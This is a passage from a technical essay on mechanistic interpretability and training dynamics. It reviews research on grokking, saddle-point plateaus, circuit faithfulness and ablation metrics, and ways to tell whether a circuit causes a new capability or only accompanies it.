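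A delay also requires starting features that suit the task badly. Kumar and colleagues analysed a network that learns a quadratic function of D inputs. The network needs about D²/(2ε) examples with its starting features, where ε measures how strongly those features respond to quadratic patterns, but only a number proportional to D with learned features. For D = 100 and ε = 0.25, that is 20,000 examples with the starting features and some multiple of 100 with learned ones. If the dataset's size is between the two, the network can generalise only after it has learned features.

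This account offers a reason why the network changes without weight decay, and researchers can move the event by changing α. It doesn't explain why the features for modular addition should be waves.

### Rounding errors

Kumar and colleagues' modular-arithmetic network minimised squared error. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that with the more common cross-entropy loss, a network without weight decay may get stuck because of rounding errors.

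Suppose there are two possible answers and the logit of the right one is ahead by d. The loss is then

ln(1 + e^(−d)).

After memorisation, the network can keep lowering this loss by scaling up its logits. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient then points largely in this direction, so training makes little progress on anything else. Eventually the logits become too large for the computer to calculate the loss accurately. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1, so when d exceeds about 16.6, the computed loss is zero and the part of the gradient that comes from the right answer vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities.

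Two changes to training tested the explanation. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a slower-growing function let networks grok without weight decay. Removing the part of each update that only rescales the weights made them generalise with much less delay.

These results bear on the dispute about whether grokking needs weight decay. Weight decay also keeps the logits within a range the computer can handle, so a network that never generalises without it may be failing for numerical reasons rather than because it lacks a preference for efficient circuits. Numerical limits explain why some networks stay on the plateau indefinitely, but not which solution a network finds once it can learn again.

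### Plateaus near saddle points

A plateau followed by a steep drop can also occur without memorisation, weight decay or rounding errors. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the simplest case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. Their two-layer network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but two layers train differently because each one's gradient depends on the other's weights.

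For suitable inputs and starting weights, learning splits into independent modes, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. Let s be a mode's strength in the data, and a and b its strengths in the two layers. The mode contributes ½(s − ab)² to the loss, so gradient descent gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows

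du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the mutual reinforcement from the example of the starred names, with the levelling-off included. If u starts at u₀, the mode is half learned at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). It rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength in a time of ln(81)/(2s), wherever it started:

| Strength in the data, s | Half learned if u₀ = 0.001 | Half learned if u₀ = 0.000001 | Time from 10% to 90% |
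|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 13.1 | 4.4 |

With the smallest starting value in the table, each mode is almost complete before the next begins to rise, so the loss falls in three separate steps.

The plateaus occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. At a = b = 0, increasing both strengths lowers the loss, while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it. A network that starts nearby leaves slowly, learns the strongest mode, and then approaches another saddle point where the weaker modes are still close to zero.

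The solution explains the timing and speed of each drop using only the data and the starting weights. It does not identify components, since a mode can be spread over every hidden unit. However, the plateau is in the training loss, whereas in grokking the training loss is already low. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) extends the analysis to a small non-linear network learning addition modulo 20. The researchers encoded each number as a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in steps, with one saddle point for each.

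Saddle points also appear in experiments that vary something other than training time. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) gradually increased the penalty on the squared weights of a digit classifier, retraining it at each value. They focused on five abrupt jumps in error, where the network stopped recognising particular digits. The error jumped at the same norms in three networks with different solutions. The result links saddle points to recognisable abilities, but the jumps happen at particular penalty strengths, which do not correspond to steps in an ordinary training run.

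An abrupt change in the weights may not even affect the loss curve. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, analyse a one-layer linear network whose target contains a single pattern. Each step of size ε replaces a fraction ε of the current weights with the target. The pattern separates abruptly from the random starting weights when

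[1 − (1 − ε)^t]² = (1 − ε)^(2t) σ²√r,

where σ is the scale of the starting weights and r is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. For σ = r = 1 and ε = 0.01, this happens after about 69 steps. Yet the loss in this model falls by about 2 per cent at every step, before and after the transition. Anyone who explains a training event by a transition of this kind therefore has to show that performance depends on it.

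### The local learning coefficient

Another whole-network quantity measures how much the weights can vary around a solution without raising the loss. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly as

volume ∝ ε^λ

when ε becomes small. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the loss stays below ε over a range proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4.

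The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. For a learner that has seen n examples, the theory favours the solution with the smallest value of

n × loss + λ ln n.

If one solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 40, the first is preferable up to about 5,100 examples and the second beyond that. A small increase in data can therefore cause an abrupt switch to a more complex solution.

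Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, estimated the coefficient at successive checkpoints of small transformers. They used the shape of its curve to divide training into stages, then examined what had changed in each. In a language model, the stages matched known developments, such as learning word-pair frequencies and forming attention heads that continue repeated patterns.

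Researchers can use the coefficient to look for changes without first choosing a circuit. But so far they have matched it to known events only in retrospect, and a change in λ doesn't show which components changed. The theory also concerns an ideal learner that receives more data, whereas an optimiser takes steps from particular starting weights. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, compares such theories to a phase diagram in metallurgy, which shows which state of a metal is stable but not how long it takes to form. Dong proposes a formula for the rate that, unlike the coefficient, relies on circuits, because it depends on how many parts of a circuit are still missing. With constants fitted on five language models, the formula estimated when a circuit appeared in held-out models with a median error of about 5 per cent.

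### Grokking without a neural network

The hardest case for circuit explanations is a system that groks without attention heads, neurons or layers. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, observed this in kernel machines, which answer a new question by comparing it with the training examples. In one version, the similarity between inputs x and x′ is (xᵀMx′)², where the matrix M determines which features of the inputs matter. An ordinary kernel machine keeps M fixed. Mallinar and colleagues used a Recursive Feature Machine, which repeats two steps:

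1. Fit the training data exactly, using the current M.
2. Measure how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, average this over the training examples, and use the result to build a new M.

The second step uses derivatives with respect to the inputs, but the procedure never trains weights by gradient descent. The training loss is zero at every iteration.

On addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly moved for about eight iterations. Accuracy then rose quickly to 100 per cent. M had been changing throughout. For addition, the block of M that links the second number of one pair to the first number of another became striped, so that its entries depended only on the difference between the two numbers. The block's distance from perfect stripes fell almost linearly while the test loss was flat.

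A small calculation shows that stripes help because they tend to make pairs with the same sum look more alike. At first, the machine counts two pairs as similar only if they have the same number in the same position. With stripes, comparing (a, b) with (a′, b′) also brings in two entries, one that depends on a′ − b and one that depends on a − b′. These differences are equal exactly when the two pairs have the same sum. For example, both are −7 for (10, 20) and (13, 17). Equal differences make the two entries identical, so they reinforce each other. The particular values in the stripes matter little. Kernel machines given random striped features generalised better than machines that learned their own features.

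Mallinar and colleagues conclude that no general explanation of grokking can depend on weight norm, circuit efficiency or a particular optimiser. They also reject the shift from lazy to rich training as a general explanation, because M improves gradually from the start. The experiment does show that none of these is necessary for a grokking curve. But two systems can have similar curves for different reasons, so the result doesn't refute the evidence that weight decay, α and the norm alter the delay in neural networks. The experiment also still involves some preference for small solutions, because an exact fit of this kind selects the function with the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel, among all those that match the training data.

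The result also gives some support to circuit explanations. The kernel machine has no circuit in the usual sense, but before test performance improves, it acquires a structure that makes the right computation possible. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a related kernel machine with striped matrices, trained on the full subtraction table, carries out a version of the Fourier algorithm. The most likely shared cause of the delay is therefore the time needed to build suitable features.

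An experiment supports this. Neural networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the table with ordinary inputs did not reach perfect test accuracy within 3,000 epochs. They reached it within several hundred when the researchers transformed the inputs with a random striped matrix.

The kernel experiments leave open why the procedure finds stripes and why the test loss stays flat until the stripes are well developed. The case against the lazy-to-rich account is also weaker for neural networks, because their stripes on addition and subtraction began to improve only after a delay.

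### Deriving the waves from the training data

Researchers have recently tried to use the training data to predict which features a network will learn. For modular addition, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* starts with how often each second number occurs with each answer, given the first number x. The answer is always x places further round the circle than the second number, so this statistic is a shift by x. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every such shift, with only their phase changing. When the starting weights are small, the statistic dominates the gradient, and each wave in each neuron grows independently of the others. The theory therefore derives the waves without assuming them. The same method predicted the frequencies that appeared when networks learned XOR.

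Within a neuron, a wave has three strengths, one for each input number and one for the output. Each grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it. If all three equal x and their phases match, the equation is

dx/dt = Cx² − λx,

where C depends on the data and λ is now the strength of weight decay. The wave grows if x starts above λ/C and dies out if it starts below. This is the mutual reinforcement of the two-layer linear network with a third factor, which makes a strong wave's lead grow even faster. Weight decay then decides which waves survive, as well as how quickly the norm falls.

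The accompanying experiments replaced 10 per cent of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels and failed on unseen pairs. With moderate decay, it generalised without fitting the random labels. With twice that much decay, it failed to converge.

He and colleagues add a result about timing. In their simplified network, the winning wave dominates its neuron after a time of roughly

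ln(p)/(pκ),

where p is the modulus and κ is the size of the starting weights. Smaller starting weights therefore delay the wave, as they delayed the modes of the linear network. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, includes lazy training in the same sequence. The output layer first fits the random features. Its gradient then carries enough information about the labels for each hidden unit to learn a feature separately, and later the units interact so that training concentrates on the features still missing.

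These theories join the two kinds of explanation. They describe how a wave grows in a particular neuron, which is part of the circuit, and they derive the law of its growth from the optimiser and the data. They could replace one use of circuit analysis by letting researchers learn which features to expect without a finished network. To predict accuracy as well as when each wave grows, they must also describe how the neurons work together. According to He and colleagues, each neuron also supports wrong answers, and most of this support cancels only when many neurons with different frequencies and phases contribute. In networks they built by hand with 128 neurons, the average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four and practically zero with all eleven.

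The predictions about timing are still incomplete. The timing proofs by He and colleagues apply only to training on the full table with a quadratic activation function, so they don't cover the delay between fitting and generalising. Their account of the later stages of grokking is based only on experiments.

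## Whether the circuit has been described correctly

A circuit explanation of a training event fails if the circuit does not work as described. Researchers may have missed some components, included others that do nothing, or misunderstood what the components compute. They usually check for these mistakes at a single checkpoint, before asking whether the circuit's formation caused the event.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

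Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three tests that have become standard in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In the circuit they found, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass on where it occurred, and a group called name movers copies the other name to the output.

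"Interpretability in the Wild" measures performance by the difference in logits between the correct name and the other name. F(M) is the average difference for the full model M, and F(C) is the average after knocking out everything outside the circuit C. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it kept 87 per cent of the performance.

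A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. Each is faithful on its own. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same damage. For every set K of components in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If C includes only one of the two copies and K is that whole copy, nothing is left of C, but the model still answers correctly. GPT-2 small behaved a little like this. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying.

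Minimality requires every component to matter under some condition. In the example with two copies, removing part of one copy has no effect while the other copy works, but does a lot of damage once the other copy is removed. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit passed this test, though some contributed as little as 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish, because a circuit with n components has 2ⁿ subsets to check. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between circuit and model. But when the researchers searched for the subsets that produced the largest gap, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so even this unusually careful description was incomplete. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, so anyone judging by faithfulness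 alone would have chosen the less complete circuit.

The description did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when an extra sentence repeats "Mary". With such a sentence, the model preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent normally and 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead.

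### Swapping intermediate values

An explanation can identify the right components but give the wrong algorithm. Causal abstraction tests the algorithm by matching each of its intermediate values to particular activations in the network. If the match is right, changing a value in the algorithm should have the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network. An interchange intervention uses activation patching to replace the activations from one input, the base, with those from another, the source.

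Take the invented transformer that reads three names and outputs the starred one. Suppose researchers suspect that a certain group of activations stores either the place of the starred name in the list or the name itself. Ordinary testing on such lists can't separate the two, but an interchange intervention can. Let the base be "Ann, \*Bob, Cal" and the source "\*Dee, Eve, Fay":

| Suspected content | Value in the base | Value from the source | Predicted output after the swap |
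|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the starred name | 2 | 1 | Ann |
| The starred name itself | Bob | Dee | Dee |

The researchers repeat this for many pairs of lists. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A perfect score is 1, but the lowest plausible score is not always 0. If swapping the activations had no effect, the output would stay "Bob", and the place hypothesis would still predict the output correctly whenever the star was in the same place in both lists, which is a third of the time.

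### The choice of ablation

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and which tokens to ablate them at. When they retested the GPT-2 circuit, which had originally scored 87 per cent, other reasonable choices gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

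Even the order of averaging can change the percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average to 138 per cent.

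The choice of ablation method can also determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiled program, so they knew its algorithm exactly. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which replaces the connection's value with one from another input and so changes nothing. Both results are correct, because zero ablation finds everything the model needs for the task, while resampling finds only what distinguishes one input from another.

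Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a small language model that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied. The neurons supply a constant signal that the model needs, and nothing suggests that they carry information about any particular city. By the usual standards, the zeroing result alone would have made them look like part of a circuit for capitals.

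The same mistake could easily occur when tracking a circuit through training. If researchers zeroed those neurons at every checkpoint, the damage would grow as the model came to depend on their constant signal, and a plot of that damage could look like the formation of a circuit for capitals. Resampling the neurons' activations at the same checkpoints would reveal the error.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

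Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass strict tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and on average each had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions matched either one perfectly. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

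The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. XOR is also an extreme case because it has only four inputs, and many descriptions will fit so little behaviour. The circuits also only had to reproduce the output on their own, and a completeness test would presumably have eliminated some of them.

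There is a mathematical reason to expect several circuits in large models too. Forty optional connections have about a trillion subsets, and many of these must add up to nearly the same output. If the right answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small differences don't change the prediction. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses this argument to prove that faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for the same task. The proof does not imply that the intact model relies on all of them.

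Yavuz looked for such alternatives in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. The questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons with their activations from the first step often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

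Circuits with different components can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy the token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. An automated method called ACDC found the circuits by removing each connection that could be cut with little change to the output. The researchers ran it three times on each model for each of four bands of token frequency, from rare to common, and for a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

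Circuits for rare and common tokens differed. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable. Yet when the researchers added connections found in only one band to a shared core, performance on the other bands improved 81 to 97 per cent as much as performance on that band. In all but the smallest model, connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

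The most likely explanation is that many connections were interchangeable and ACDC selected different ones each time. The researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules that did use different components, and their tests detected the difference. This makes it less likely that they missed a large difference between rare and common tokens, though they did not look for specialisation within a component.

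### Choosing between candidate circuits

If overlap is a poor guide, faithfulness seems the obvious way to compare circuits. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that two automated methods could both recover most of the components in earlier, hand-tested circuits, but that one method's circuits were clearly less faithful. They therefore recommend comparing circuits by faithfulness.

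Faithfulness scores can also rank the wrong circuit higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size on 14 tasks, ten of them in partly artificial models with known mechanisms. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked its answers on new prompts. Among circuits that four automated methods had found in ordinary language models, the one with worse answers got the higher score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs.

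Those errors mostly did little harm, lowering performance on the new prompts by one or two percentage points on average. Zero ablation could be far worse. On one task with a known mechanism, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 72 per cent of comparisons between the known circuit and altered versions, with an average loss of 61 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to replacing the signals outside the circuit. This gives the circuit's components inputs they would not normally receive, which disrupts some circuits more than others. Restoring part of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected pairs. The researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows that at least one usually works, but not that most do. Their check on new prompts also replaced the signals outside the circuit, so it doesn't directly show how the circuit behaves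 in the intact model.

A further problem is that a necessary circuit may have little to do with the task in particular. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples. They then measured how consistent the circuits were between examples and how specific they were to the task. One of their two extraction methods gave these results:

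| Parts considered | Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The other method produced the same contrast. Circuits made of heads and layers were consistent but not specific, largely because different tasks shared MLP layers, whereas circuits made of neurons were specific but had few neurons that recurred from one example to the next. Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the heads and layers found only in its circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on other tasks.

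During training, an MLP layer could become useful for many tasks just as the model's accuracy on one of them rises. Ablating that layer would then destroy the model's ability to do that task. To call the layer the circuit for that task, researchers would also have to show that ablating it harms other tasks less.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers disagree about the right level of detail even for modular addition. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, attention heads helped to multiply waves, which gave the sum of two angles. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), a 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues showed that other training settings can lead to a different algorithm. The original became known as the clock and the new one as the pizza, and a single network can contain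 both.

Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. After the attention layer, a clock network has the point at the angle w(a + b). A pizza network has the midpoint between the two numbers,

(½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)], ½[sin(wa) + sin(wb)]).

This is what a head produces if it attends equally to both numbers, since it can then only average them. The midpoint lies in the direction w(a + b)/2, or directly opposite, at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. For addition modulo 5 with k = 1, the pairs that add up to 1 give:

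| Pair | Clock: angle | Pizza: angle of the midpoint | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 72° | 36° | 0.81 |
| 2 and 4 | 72° | 216° | 0.31 |
| 3 and 3 | 72° | 216° | 1 |

In the clock algorithm, all three pairs share one point. In the pizza algorithm, they share a line through the centre but can be at either end of it, so the MLP layer has to identify the line whichever end they are at, which it can do by taking absolute values. The signal for 2 and 4 is less than half as strong as the signal for 0 and 1, so a pizza network with a single frequency should be less confident about 2 and 4 than about 0 and 1, but a clock network should not be. The two algorithms can therefore give the same answers with different patterns of confidence, although using several frequencies makes the difference smaller.

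Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for a more general description that would also cover tasks such as combining permutations. In their algorithm, the network represents each element a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The logit for a candidate c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the description in terms of waves is a special case.

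In a network trained on the 120 permutations of five objects, two such representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and keeping only those two lowered the test loss by 70 per cent. But McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained in the same way and found a different algorithm, based on cosets. Cosets divide the elements into equally sized, regularly spaced sets, such as {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} in addition modulo 6. A description can evidently fit the logits and pass an ablation test while researchers still disagree about how the network computes the logits.

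McCracken and colleagues propose one abstract algorithm that covers clocks, pizzas and cosets. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, the neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every set. The frequencies rarely divide the modulus exactly, so the sets have imprecise boundaries, and the researchers call them approximate cosets.

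This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only logarithmically with the modulus. That gives a way to test it, which matters because an account this general could easily fit any network. According to its formula, six random frequencies are enough for modulus 113 to give a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by at least a tenth of its own value. For a modulus of a million, 13 are enough. The number of frequencies counted in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

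The abstract algorithm leaves out how the network combines a and b, which is where clocks and pizzas differ. Whether that omission matters depends on the event being explained. One explanation can cover both kinds of network if late generalisation happens because the waves in the embedding are slow to form, but if the delay comes from attention heads learning to multiply, the explanation applies only to clocks.

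### Seeds, model sizes and checkpoints

The level of detail also matters when researchers compare training runs. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds learned different representations, in different numbers and in a different order. Their results support weak universality, in which only the underlying principles recur, rather than strong universality, in which similar training always produces the same circuits. In their main network, one representation appeared at around epoch 250 and the other at around epoch 50,000, but another seed might have learned neither.

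*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares the attention scores of heads in language models trained from different seeds. The scores are directly comparable because they refer to the same tokens. The paper warns that researchers who analyse a single head without such a comparison do not know whether that head is representative.

An algorithm can also stay the same during training while the components that carry it out change. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues found this when it followed the circuit for completing names, and another for continuing sequences, through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights. An explanation that names particular heads could therefore fail at a later checkpoint even if the model still uses the algorithm it describes.

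Some apparent changes may be measurement errors. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, two extractions from the largest model shared less than 40 per cent of their connections, although the weights were identical. A similar overlap between two checkpoints would therefore not be evidence that the circuit had changed. Researchers need to repeat the extraction at each checkpoint to know how much variation to expect. Li and Subramani found that consistency across examples also changes during training. In OLMo-2-1B, examples of the same task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens, and fewer later.

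### What a circuit claim has to specify

Before a circuit can explain a training curve, researchers have to state:

- which behaviour the circuit produces, on which inputs
- what they replace when they ablate the rest of the network, and how they measure the result
- whether the claim concerns particular heads, a particular algorithm, or any circuit with the same function
- what would count as the same circuit at another checkpoint or in another run.

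"The circuit formed at step 4,000" could mean that certain heads began to work then, or that the network first carried out the algorithm then, whether or not it used those heads. These can happen at different times if the heads took over from others that did the same job earlier in training.

Nanda and colleagues' account of grokking is unusually precise on most of these points. The definition of restricted loss specifies the task, the waves to keep and the measure of success. But restricted loss should also fall in a pizza network, because keeping only the waves in a + b roughly replaces the varying distance from the centre with its average, and the right answer still scores highest. A fall in restricted loss therefore shows that the useful waves have reached the output, but not that the attention heads have learned to multiply.

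## Telling a cause from a correlate during training

Researchers can describe a circuit correctly and show that it formed just as the network improved, even if the circuit did not contribute to the improvement. Training adjusts every weight at every step, so many internal changes happen around the same time as any training event, and most of them are only correlates.

### The causal diagrams

Let S stand for the training conditions (the data, architecture and settings), M for the formation of a circuit, and Y for a new capability. In a chain, the conditions build the circuit and the circuit produces the capability:

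S → M → Y

In a fork, the same conditions produce both separately, and the circuit does nothing for the capability:

M ← S → Y

Imagine 200 training runs, half on repetitive text and half on shuffled text. The circuit forms in 90 of the runs on repetitive text and 10 of the runs on shuffled text. Overall, the capability appears in 82 of the 100 runs with the circuit and in 18 of the 100 without it. That looks like good evidence for the circuit, but both diagrams can produce these totals:

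| Text | Circuit formed? | Runs with the capability (fork) | Runs with the capability (chain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | Yes | 81 of 90 | 74 of 90 |
| Repetitive | No | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Shuffled | Yes | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Shuffled | No | 9 of 90 | 16 of 90 |

In the fork, the text causes both the circuit and the capability, so runs on the same kind of text are equally likely to gain the capability with or without the circuit. On repetitive text, for example, 90 per cent of runs gain it either way. In the chain, the text affects the capability only through the circuit, so once we know whether the circuit formed, knowing the kind of text doesn't help us predict whether the run gains the capability.

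Comparing seeds under identical conditions can therefore distinguish the two diagrams, but not reliably. Some initial weights might favour both the circuit and the capability, making them another common cause. Or the circuit might form about equally well in every run, leaving nothing to compare. Changing M directly while leaving S alone is safer. With the circuit blocked in all 100 runs on repetitive text, about 90 would still gain the capability if the fork is correct, compared with about 18 if the chain is correct.

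In real cases, the conditions can act partly through the circuit and partly by another route. Y can also influence M. Once a network predicts some examples well, those examples contribute less to the gradient, and the remaining errors may then drive the circuit's formation.

### What each kind of evidence excludes

From weakest to strongest, the usual kinds of evidence are:

| Evidence | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
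|---|---|---|
| M and Y appear at the same time | An unrelated circuit that formed at some other time | A common cause, or Y producing M |
| M appears before Y | Y producing M | A common cause that affects M sooner |
| Ablating M at the last checkpoint removes Y | M being idle in the finished network | Whether M had any role when Y first appeared |
| Ablating M removes Y at every checkpoint from the event onwards | M having taken over from something else later | Whether Y would have appeared anyway by another route |
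| Blocking, delaying, advancing or installing M changes Y to match | A common cause | Side effects of the intervention |

If two changes happen at the same time, that is only weak evidence that one caused the other. A gap between them is also weak evidence against a causal link, because a cause can take effect late. In Nanda and colleagues' account of grokking, the network was developing the rule for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped.

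An earlier start is more informative, but several things usually precede an event. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied small transformers that improved abruptly on algorithmic tasks. During the plateau, the networks often developed a partial solution, their outputs became repetitive, and their internal representations of different tokens became nearly parallel. The order of events alone can't show which of these changes contributed to the improvement. The order can also depend on how M and Y are measured. If M counts as present once a single head has specialised, but Y requires the whole network to answer correctly, M will tend to appear earlier.

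Ablation at the last checkpoint shows what the finished network depends on. Suppose a network first learns to close brackets using circuit A at step 10,000, and circuit B has replaced A by step 50,000. Ablating B in the finished network destroys the ability, while ablating A has no effect. Anyone relying on this test would conclude that B produced the ability at step 10,000, when B did not yet exist.

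Repeating the ablation at many checkpoints would correctly identify A as the source of the ability at step 10,000. But if A had never formed, B might have produced the same ability at step 10,500. In that case, A produced the ability in the actual run, but the ability would have appeared only slightly later without it. Only training without A can show what would have happened.

### Intervening on formation

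Researchers can change how a circuit forms by adding a penalty to the loss, restricting which weights receive updates, building part of the circuit into the architecture, or copying in components from a trained network, as Furuta and colleagues did with embeddings. For pattern-continuing heads, researchers have both changed the architecture and clamped heads to fixed activity during training.

If M causes Y, blocking M should prevent Y, and installing M at the start of training should remove the wait for Y. Delaying M by 5,000 steps should delay Y by about as much, unless Y also depends on something that develops later than M. Delaying M often gives more convincing evidence than blocking it, because almost any serious damage to training can remove a capability. A general slowdown could also delay Y, but it would delay unrelated abilities too.

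In the cleanest test, researchers train several copies of a checkpoint from shortly before the event, changing one factor in some of them. The copies share the same history up to that checkpoint. Barez and colleagues call this a forked-run experiment. Copies can also drift apart by chance. In a 2020 study that they describe, Frankle and colleagues restarted training from different checkpoints with different random noise in the updates. Copies made early could end up at solutions separated by a region of higher loss, while copies made later tended to reach solutions joined by a straight path of low loss. An early fork therefore needs several unaltered copies to show how much difference chance makes.

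### Syntactic attention in BERT

The best-known intervention of this kind on a language model is the BERT experiment in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra cites in the argument from development. The paper calls the grammatical pattern in BERT's attention "syntactic attention structure".

A grammatical parse links each word to the word it depends on. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests", and "nests" depends on "builds". Chen and colleagues measured how well attention matched such links:

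1. For each head, they paired every word with the word that had the highest attention weight to or from it, and treated this as the head's guess at the link.
2. For each type of relation, such as verb and object, they chose the head with the most correct guesses.
3. They calculated the share of all links that these chosen heads got right, using 1,000 newspaper documents.

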